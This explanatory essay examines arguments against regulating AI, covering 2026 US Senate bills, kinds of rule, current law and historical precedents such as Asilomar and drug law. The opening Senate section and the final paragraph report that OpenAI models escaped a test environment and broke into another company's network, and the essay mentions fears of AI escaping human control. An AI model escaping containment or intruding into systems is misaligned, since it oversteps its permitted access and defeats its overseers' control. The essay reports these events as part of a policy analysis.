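# Arguments Against Regulating AI: Scientific Precedent, Regulators' Expertise, Doubts About Danger, and International Competition

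## What do opponents of AI regulation object to?

AI regulation means binding rules on how companies, governments and researchers build, release and use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from requiring a published safety plan to banning the most capable systems. Most of the current dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. Opponents include legislators, companies, economists and some AI researchers, and few of them oppose every rule. They mainly argue that governments have not usually regulated science before harm appeared, that officials lack the expertise to write good rules, that the danger is doubtful, and that restraint at home gives foreign rivals an advantage.

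### The Senate in September 2026

Two attempts to pass an AI safety law failed in the US Senate within two weeks, after a summer in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. Both sponsors asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless even one senator objects. Neither failure therefore shows how a majority would have voted.

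John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went first, on September 16, with his AI Emergency Button Act. It would require every advanced AI model on sale in the United States to have a "kill switch" for shutting it down, held by the developer rather than the government. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy feared that self-improving AI systems could, at worst, escape human control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, described the bill as Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

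Paul objected partly to the procedure. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he told reporters afterwards that only a "crazy" Senate would set rules for a whole industry in a single day's floor session. He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the structure of the rules. He also thought the mandate was far too broad. He said it could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyze prescriptions. Both objections rested on his view that Congress should understand the technology before it acts. He warned that haste could kill innovation, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.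 Kennedy told Fox News that he saw no appetite in his own party for doing anything.

On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried with a larger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market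 listings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner had promised to keep pushing the bill.

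Cruz does not oppose all AI law, however. He told the Senate that he shared the concern about safety warnings, and he was negotiating a bill of his own with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted Cruz as saying the bill addressed catastrophic risk "involving biological or nuclear threats". The talks had stalled by the morning of his objection to Warner. Cruz said that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

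Other Republican leaders went further than either objector. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could police themselves, and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its edge over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these remarks, along with dissent within the party. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted industry to take the lead and Congress to codify some of the results. Josh Hawley of Missouri dissented more strongly and supports mandatory testing before release.

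### Kinds of rule

The word "regulation" covers duties of very different weight, and an objection to one may not touch another.

Disclosure is the lightest duty. A developer must publish information such as how it tests its models and what it will do if a test finds something dangerous. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Even light duties meet resistance when they include audits. According to a story ArcaMax carried, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported an Obernolte–Trahan draft in general but said that its audit and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets.

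Incident reporting rules, such as Warner's 30-day and 72-hour deadlines, require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. The duty exists before any harm, but the developer has to do little until there is an incident to report.

In outside testing, someone other than the developer examines the model, usually before release. The tester may be a government agency or an external auditor, an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims. Warner had earlier proposed a narrower law of this type, the Secure AI Act, which would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before it went on the market. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the developer would not need approval to release the model and would not have to fix any problems the agency found.

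Under licensing, by contrast, a developer needs an authority's approval before releasing a model or, in stricter versions, before training it. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, has called for a law requiring certification of new models, and for a new federal agency. Warner's AI Safety Board would fall between testing and licensing, because it could enforce standards as well as examine models.

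A ban or pause is the strictest form of AI regulation. Gold reported in September that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was planning a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The kill switch is hard to place on this scale because it is a design requirement, and how burdensome it is depends mostly on who may use it. Kennedy would leave its use to the company. A House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A developer that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office.

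Rules also differ in what they apply to. A rule on research limits what scientists and companies may investigate or train, even if they never release the result. A rule on models covers the finished general-purpose system, however customers use it. A rule on uses covers a particular application, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays, and may bind a hospital or an employer that has never trained a model. Paul's question about prescription software concerns uses. The Lieu–Moran bill is a narrow rule on models. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A pause on development is a rule on research, and the only one of the three that would stop work before a product exists.

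Many people who oppose regulating AI in advance accept liability after harm. Regulation in advance ("ex ante") imposes binding duties that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, disclosure or licensing. Liability after harm ("ex post") makes those who cause damage pay for it or face penalties. Some legislators want both. Khanna's plan, for example, combines certification with liability and criminal penalties for companies.

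### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest statute. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, though the European Commission has moved to delay some of those duties. The Act places separate duties on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, noted that the EU issued its guidelines on transparency five days before the enforcement date of August 2, 2026. The Act exempts models used only for scientific research.

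In the United States, the binding rules on frontier safety come mostly from states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but its duties do not begin until January 1, 2027. Both laws are relatively light, and neither requires a license.

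Federal law has no equivalent. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit frontier models for government cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but they may decline. The executive branch also has older powers, and any argument that existing powers are enough has to account for how it has used them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order on June 30. This account comes from a letter by Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators, published in his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Without denying that the security concern might be real,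 the senators complained that unpredictable intervention with no public standard would itself drive customers to Chinese models.

On the day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill, technology executives met Trump at the White House and signed a set of voluntary promises. Roll Call reported the text under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), calls the commitments the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, but the Accord remains voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their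 own external auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

The other unsettled matter is preemption, in which a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws. Opponents of state rules have tried it repeatedly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the moratorium's defeat to Republican opposition. Preemption split Republicans again that winter and stayed out of the annual defense bill, according to Everett's *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order against states with "cumbersome" AI rules and threatened their grant funding, though Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) noted that the order could face challenges in court. Sen. Brian Schatz has since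 led a bill to repeal the order, according to his office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

Newer proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act, would set federal duties in exchange for blocking some state laws. The Act would block state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it support among some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Congress had not reached a deal by the November 3 midterms, and Cruz's timetable pushed the question into the session that followed.

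### The four arguments

Politicians rarely state their premises in full, so each argument below is a reconstruction in its strongest short form. An opponent of regulation may accept one without accepting the others.

The argument from scientific precedent supports permissionless innovation, the view that new technology should be allowed by default and restricted only once harm is shown. None of the senators put it quite this way in September, though Paul's wish to understand AI before regulating it comes close.

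1. Governments have mostly let science and technology proceed, and have acted only after harm appeared.
2. That practice has done more good than rules in advance would have done.
3. AI resembles those earlier technologies in the ways that matter: its harms will show early, and people will be able to correct them.
4. Therefore governments should not regulate AI in advance, and should rely on liability after harm.

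Some opponents doubt that regulators know enough about AI to make decisions about it. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a Senate hearing at which Cruz mocked official guidance on "best practices", suggesting that it treated AI engineers as if they could not build responsibly "without the bureaucrats".

1. A rule does more good than harm only if its makers know which systems are dangerous and which measures make them safer.
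2. Governments do not know this, and cannot learn it as fast as the technology changes.
3. Developers know more, and have reason enough to act on what they know.
4. Therefore governments should leave technical decisions about safety to developers.

Trump's "hoax" claim is the crudest version of the argument that AI's danger is doubtful. A more careful version is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. This version doesn't assume a conspiracy, and it can hold even if AI poses some danger.

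1. A costly rule needs good evidence of serious marginal risk.
2. The evidence that frontier models pose such a risk is weak.
3. If better evidence arrives, there will still be time to act on it.
4. Therefore governments should not impose costly rules now.

Johnson and Cruz both relied on the argument from international competition. It can persuade people who think AI is very dangerous, because they may fear a rival's AI more than their own country's.

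1. Binding rules slow down the developers who must obey them.
2. Rivals, above all China, will not accept similar rules.
3. Slower developers lose their lead, and that loss would do more damage than the rules would prevent.
4. Therefore no country should bind its own developers alone.

Opponents often make three further claims alongside these arguments. The first, found in Trump's remark about existing powers, is that if current law already covers the harms, new rules add cost but no protection. The second is that regulation risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This strengthens the argument from expertise, since an agency that must learn from the companies may end up serving them. The third is that rules reduce innovation, which matters most to the argument from competition because its opening premise depends on that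 claim.

The table shows how each argument, if entirely sound, would affect each kind of rule. "Defeated" means the argument would rule it out. "Weakened" means the argument would count against it but leave room for mild or well-designed versions.

| Argument | Disclosure | Incident reporting | Outside testing | Licensing | Ban or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific precedent | Weakened | Survives | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |
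| Expertise | Survives | Survives | Weakened | Defeated | Weakened |
| Doubtful danger | Survives | Survives | Weakened | Defeated | Defeated |
| International competition | Weakened | Survives | Weakened | Defeated | Defeated |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Disclosure is a duty imposed in advance, so a strict reading of the argument from precedent would rule it out, but publishing a safety plan doesn't stop anyone from building or releasing anything. The argument from competition counts against disclosure because rivals can read what a developer publishes. The argument from expertise is weaker against a ban than against licensing, because officials need less technical skill to enforce a simple prohibition than to judge models one at a time, although they would still need to know where to draw the line. Outside testing is the hardest to classify, because a 21-day look by an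 agency that cannot delay release burdens a developer far less than a 45-day review against enforceable standards. The strength of the argument from competition depends largely on which of the two a bill contains.

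## Has science been regulated before harm appeared?

Several well-known cases support the claim that governments have usually regulated only after harm appeared, and American drug law is probably the best example.

### Laws that followed harm

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavor and appearance but not its toxicity, since no law required a toxicity test. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because it was sold as an "elixir," which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to give the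 FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Congress tightened the law in 1962 after another disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the agency's approval before selling it.

Thalidomide is a difficult case for opponents of advance rules, though. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to clear it for sale in the United States because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The 1938 Act gave her the power to refuse, and the country had far fewer victims than West Germany as a result. Congress had passed the Act in response to an earlier disaster, but it worked as advance regulation in the case of thalidomide.

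Opponents of AI rules in Washington more often point to the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said the private sector should lead. Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm opened their 2024 op-ed, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", by praising that approach, according to Lawfare. Cruz hopes to follow it in his own AI legislation, which IAPP reports will be "intentionally and decisively light touch".

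The internet is a good precedent for opponents of AI regulation. Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted and blocked new taxes on internet access. American companies went on to lead the industry, although venture capital, public research money and a large home market also helped. Congress still imposed some rules, including a children's online privacy law in 1998, when the commercial web was only a few years old.

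Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, according to Gizmodo. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because jets did face rules that officials had begun writing before jets existed. Britain and the United States had been certifying aircraft as airworthy for decades when the first jet airliner entered service in 1952.

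### A history of overreaction

Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a different historical argument in the article *Law Proofing the Future*, which is that lawmakers have often acted early, out of fear, and badly. In Dickinson's account, people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, and the resulting laws protect established companies and go out of date.

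His first example is the printing press. The Catholic Church welcomed it as a "divine art" until Protestant reformers began to use it. Church officials then required papal authorization for new publications and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown at first punished authors and printers after publication, but by the time officials caught the printer of a seditious pamphlet, copies had already spread widely. So the Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before publication.

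Dickinson finds the same anxiety in an 1899 *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* article that warned magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion", and in the 1950s campaign against comic books. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted their own strict code to head off legislation. LeCun used the printing press in the same way in a keynote at UN Open Source Week 2026, where he spoke of "medieval obscurantism", according to the transcript published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026).

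These are good examples of bad rules, but in all of them the authorities feared ideas, so we can learn little from them about a machine that might injure people. Dickinson's elevator example is more useful because elevators could injure people. A New York department store installed one of the first passenger elevators in 1857, then removed it because customers were too frightened to ride in it. Courts dealt with elevator accidents under the ordinary law of negligence, which requires reasonable care from anyone who might foreseeably hurt others. Legislatures then added rules, some of them odd. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

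By Dickinson's own account, however, the danger was partly real. Early freight lifts had fraying ropes and caused serious accidents, and newspapers printed lurid reports of elevator deaths. The special elevator statutes followed this harm. Some were silly, but others sensibly required safety clutches and automatic doors, which few passengers today would want to do without.

Dickinson's history also creates a problem for the argument from precedent. If governments have repeatedly regulated new technologies out of fear since Gutenberg, then they have not mostly waited for harm. Dickinson's evidence supports opponents of AI rules who argue that early regulation is common and usually bad, but it counts against those who argue that early regulation is rare.

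### Asilomar

In the best-documented case of research being restricted before any harm, biologists restricted themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the work at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One step would have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the laboratory, phoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health. Berg made the hybrid DNA but gave up the plan to put it into *E. coli*.

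Berg's restraint soon mattered less, because in 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept calling Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the danger at all. Biologists worried that altered bacteria might resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer in the people they infected, although no one had seen any of this happen.

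In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until a conference could assess the risks. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a retrospective by two of the conference's organizers, reports that every laboratory complied.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. By then Watson had changed his mind and wanted to end the pause without the proposed restrictions. Other scientists objected that the draft rules would shut them out of their own research, because few laboratories had the required facilities. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.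 The organizers drafted a statement that night, and only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed it in the final vote the next day.

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) based its case for caution on ignorance of the risks rather than evidence of danger. Under its recommendations, most work could go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Precautions would be strictest at the beginning and change as scientists learned more. The statement set out four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

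| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight, as with DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that seem unlikely to make an organism more dangerous or an infection harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
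| Moderate | Work that might produce an agent with significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten liters that could make harmful products | None yet good enough |

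Berg and colleagues expected the largest gain in safety to come from using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, because an escape would then matter much less.

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976. They bound only federally funded research, but industry followed them voluntarily, according to the National Academies. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH had strong influence over university scientists because it paid for most of the work and could withhold the money.

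The public then took an interest. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor suggested that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, one of which proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Berg, who had started the debate, spent much of his time opposing these bills. Congress passed no restrictive law.

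Meanwhile, new evidence suggested that the technology was safer than feared. Scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. By February 1978, Berg could cite more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. NIH loosened the rules at the end of that year and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. Fredrickson notes that parts of the original agreement were still in the guidelines in the early 1990s.

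People have argued ever since about what the episode proves. Watson called it "hopelessly overblown" and compared it with the rush in the early 1960s to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. That comparison supports him less than he intended, because the Cuban missile crisis brought such a war very close. Berg and Singer concede that the people who had seen no risk at all were right, and that biologists had by 1995 carried out "literally millions of experiments" without incident. It is hard to credit the precautions for this record, because most of those experiments took place after NIH had relaxed them.

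Berg and Singer still defend what they did. Officials adopted strict rules that could be relaxed as knowledge grew, and most recombinant DNA experiments were eventually exempted from regulation. Fredrickson thinks a fair judgment of the conference has to ignore both the absence of disasters since then and the technology's enormous benefits, because nobody there knew about either.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) similarly distinguishes a false prediction from an unreasonable one. A scientist can think that disaster is unlikely and still favor precautions if the disaster would be large enough. But Grace also doubts that the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month,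 and safety procedures that halve the chance of an escape. Those procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilization.

Asilomar shows that scientists and a funding agency can restrict research before any harm appears and later lift most of the restrictions. It doesn't show that early alarms tend to be correct, and it is only weak evidence that containment prevented a catastrophe. The restrictions also delayed research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a laboratory that met the highest containment standard. But the field continued to develop. Genentech, the company that Boyer co-founded to exploit the technique, went public in October 1980, and its share price doubled at once.

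Some critics think the scientists at Asilomar kept too much control. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its model of scientific self-regulation than in its specific rules, and that this model can secure scientists' autonomy for a while but has ended up producing distrust. The organizers deliberately left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. A Michigan Public (2025) report on the fiftieth anniversary quoted a description of Asilomar as "this mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all kinds of ways.

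### Other restrictions before harm

Governments have gone further than Asilomar in other fields, sometimes by law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and over the plants that produced it. It also made information about designing weapons and producing fissile material secret by default, even if a private scientist had worked it out without government help.

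Whether harm had already occurred depends on how harm is defined. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed well over 100,000 people, and accidents at Los Alamos had killed two physicists. But Congress also closed off a civilian industry that did not yet exist. In 1954 it allowed private companies to enter the industry under license, before any of them had run a power reactor. American nuclear power has needed the government's permission from the start, and the cost of that requirement is a separate dispute. The secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which had spies in the wartime project and tested its first weapon in 1949.

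Embryo research is another example. After the first birth by in vitro fertilization in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. In 1984 it recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. Around that point the primitive streak appears, the first visible sign of the body's axis. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, when no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long, and many other countries adopted it. Two teams came close in 2016 and stopped their experiments because of the rule. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

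Governments also banned human reproductive cloning before anyone could do it. When Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature the next year, and Britain passed a ban in 2001. Congress never banned it, though several states did. The evidence of physical danger came from animals. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many later clones of other species died young or had serious defects. No one has produced a confirmed human clone, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the bans, since there was never much demand.

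These last two cases differ from the others because much of the objection was moral. Most supporters of the 14-day limit were not predicting an accident. They thought some experiments on embryos would be wrong even if everything went to plan, and many opponents of cloning thought the same about cloning children. These rules are precedents for restricting research in advance, but weak precedents for restricting it because of an uncertain forecast of danger.

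Research on dangerous viruses is closer to the AI debate, because people fear an accident or misuse whose effects could spread worldwide. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Experiments that give a virus new abilities like this are called gain-of-function research. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The lapses had exposed workers to possible infection but caused no outbreak.

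NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a federal panel began to review risky proposals one at a time, though it reviewed only a handful in its first years. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, Trump paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a stricter replacement. By then he and many other politicians blamed a laboratory in Wuhan for the covid-19 pandemic. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so it is uncertain whether such research had already caused harm before the latest pause.

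The most recent example is mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward mirror life, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to eat it. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence of safety appeared. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

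More than 300 people attended the anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter controls on pathogen research, reports in *spineless again* that the participants broadly agreed on red lines around mirror life and bioweapons research. Like the pause of 1974, this was an agreement among scientists and was not legally binding.

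### Three claims about precedent

| Case | Who acted | What they restricted | Harm beforehand? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 and 1962 | Congress | Sale of new drugs | Yes, deaths and birth defects | Every later drug faced review before sale |
| Elevators, from the 19th century | State legislatures | Construction and operation | Yes, fatal accidents | Some lasting safety rules, some that soon looked foolish |
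| Commercial internet, 1990s | Congress and the Clinton administration | Very little | Little | Rapid growth |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Congress | Materials, plants and information | In war and in laboratory accidents | A licensed private industry from 1954 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientists, then NIH | Certain experiments | No | Relaxation from 1978 |
| 14-day limit, 1990 | British Parliament | Growing embryos in the laboratory | No, the objection was mainly moral | No laboratory came close until 2016 |
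| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Many governments | Creating a cloned child | Only in animals | No confirmed human clone |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | White House | Federal money for some virus experiments | Laboratory lapses, no outbreak | Case-by-case review from 2017, new pause in 2025 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists | Making mirror bacteria | No | Voluntary restraint |

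Opponents of regulation often run three historical claims together, and the record treats them very differently.

One is that governments rarely restrict basic research, which is largely true. Chemists, physicists and computer scientists mostly choose their own questions, and the exceptions above are famous partly because there are so few of them. Governments have restricted methods much more than topics. In the United States, an ethics board must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it begins, whatever the subject. That rule came after harm, when the public learned in 1972 that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades. The restrictions on topics are mostly on work that many people find morally wrong and work in which the effects of one mistake might spread beyond anyone's control.

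A second claim is that governments usually regulate products only after those products have hurt someone. This holds for drugs and elevators, and even examples from the other side tend to support it. Jang notes in *We can't regulate AI* that governments have successfully regulated railroads, cars and telephones. Congress did not need to understand steam engines to require in 1887 that railroad fares be "reasonable and just", but by then Americans had been riding trains for more than fifty years.

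Some technologies, however, were regulated before they had harmed anyone. Civilian nuclear reactors needed licenses from the beginning, and genetically engineered crops faced special safety reviews. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators were stricter with these crops than with conventionally bred plants whose genetic changes nobody had examined. They called this difference scientifically indefensible.

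More importantly, the claim is about how a system of regulation begins. Once Congress had set up drug review, the FDA didn't wait for each new drug to cause harm before reviewing it. The precedent supports waiting if AI counts as a new kind of product, but it supports testing AI before use if AI is one more powerful product in a society that already tests drugs, aircraft and reactors that way.

The third claim, that nothing is regulated in advance, is false, and the 14-day limit is a clear counterexample. Few careful opponents of AI rules would defend the claim in this form, but people assume it when they say that regulating a technology before it has caused harm would be unprecedented. In *AI Regulation*, a 2023 essay, the technology investor Gil argued more carefully that most AI rules were premature because nobody could show tangible harm. Gil accepted incident reporting, however, and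 wrote that governments should regulate AI once it poses "actual existential risk". A government that followed this advice would have to act before the harm occurred, because it could not regulate after human extinction.

The opening premise of the argument from precedent is therefore only partly true. Governments have mostly waited for harm before regulating science, but some of the exceptions involve dangers of the kind that people now fear from AI. Past practice puts a burden of proof on anyone who wants to regulate early. It doesn't make early regulation illegitimate, and it can't show whether waiting was wise.

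### Choosing the cases

Either side can support its case by choosing the right examples. Dickinson's cases are mostly technologies that people feared and that turned out well, but in other cases people neglected warnings about real dangers. When leaded gasoline went on sale in the 1920s, public health experts warned that it would poison people slowly. The makers suspended sales in 1925, but within months an official committee found no grounds for a ban, and Americans then burned the fuel in their cars for most of the century.

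A list of famous restrictions has the opposite bias, because its compiler was looking for restrictions. It can show that early regulation is possible, but not how common it is. When a restricted technology does no harm, it's often unclear whether the rule worked or the fear was groundless. Asilomar is unusual because scientists later lifted most of the restrictions and no harm followed, a test no one has run on human cloning or mirror bacteria.

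A fair count would need to list every technology that serious contemporaries warned about, what governments did, and what happened afterwards. Even this would not settle much, because the possible harm varies so much from case to case. Ten false alarms about comic books and elevators would not outweigh one correct alarm about a pandemic. It is more useful to ask which past technologies resemble frontier models closely enough for us to learn from them.

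### Research and product at once

LeCun would regulate products and leave research alone. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he saw no sense in regulating AI research and development, and said that industries using AI tools would have to follow their existing rules anyway, as pharmaceutical companies do. The precedents partly support this distinction, since governments have controlled products far more often than research.

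Regulating products rather than research works well for drugs. A new compound cannot reach patients until somebody manufactures, ships and prescribes it, so a government can put its checkpoint between the laboratory and the pharmacy. With frontier models, these stages overlap. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, which makes training a kind of experiment. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, which becomes the product after some further training. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it releases the research and the product at once and cannot take either back. A model can also cause damage before it is on sale, as in the OpenAI break-in of summer 2026, which began in a test environment.

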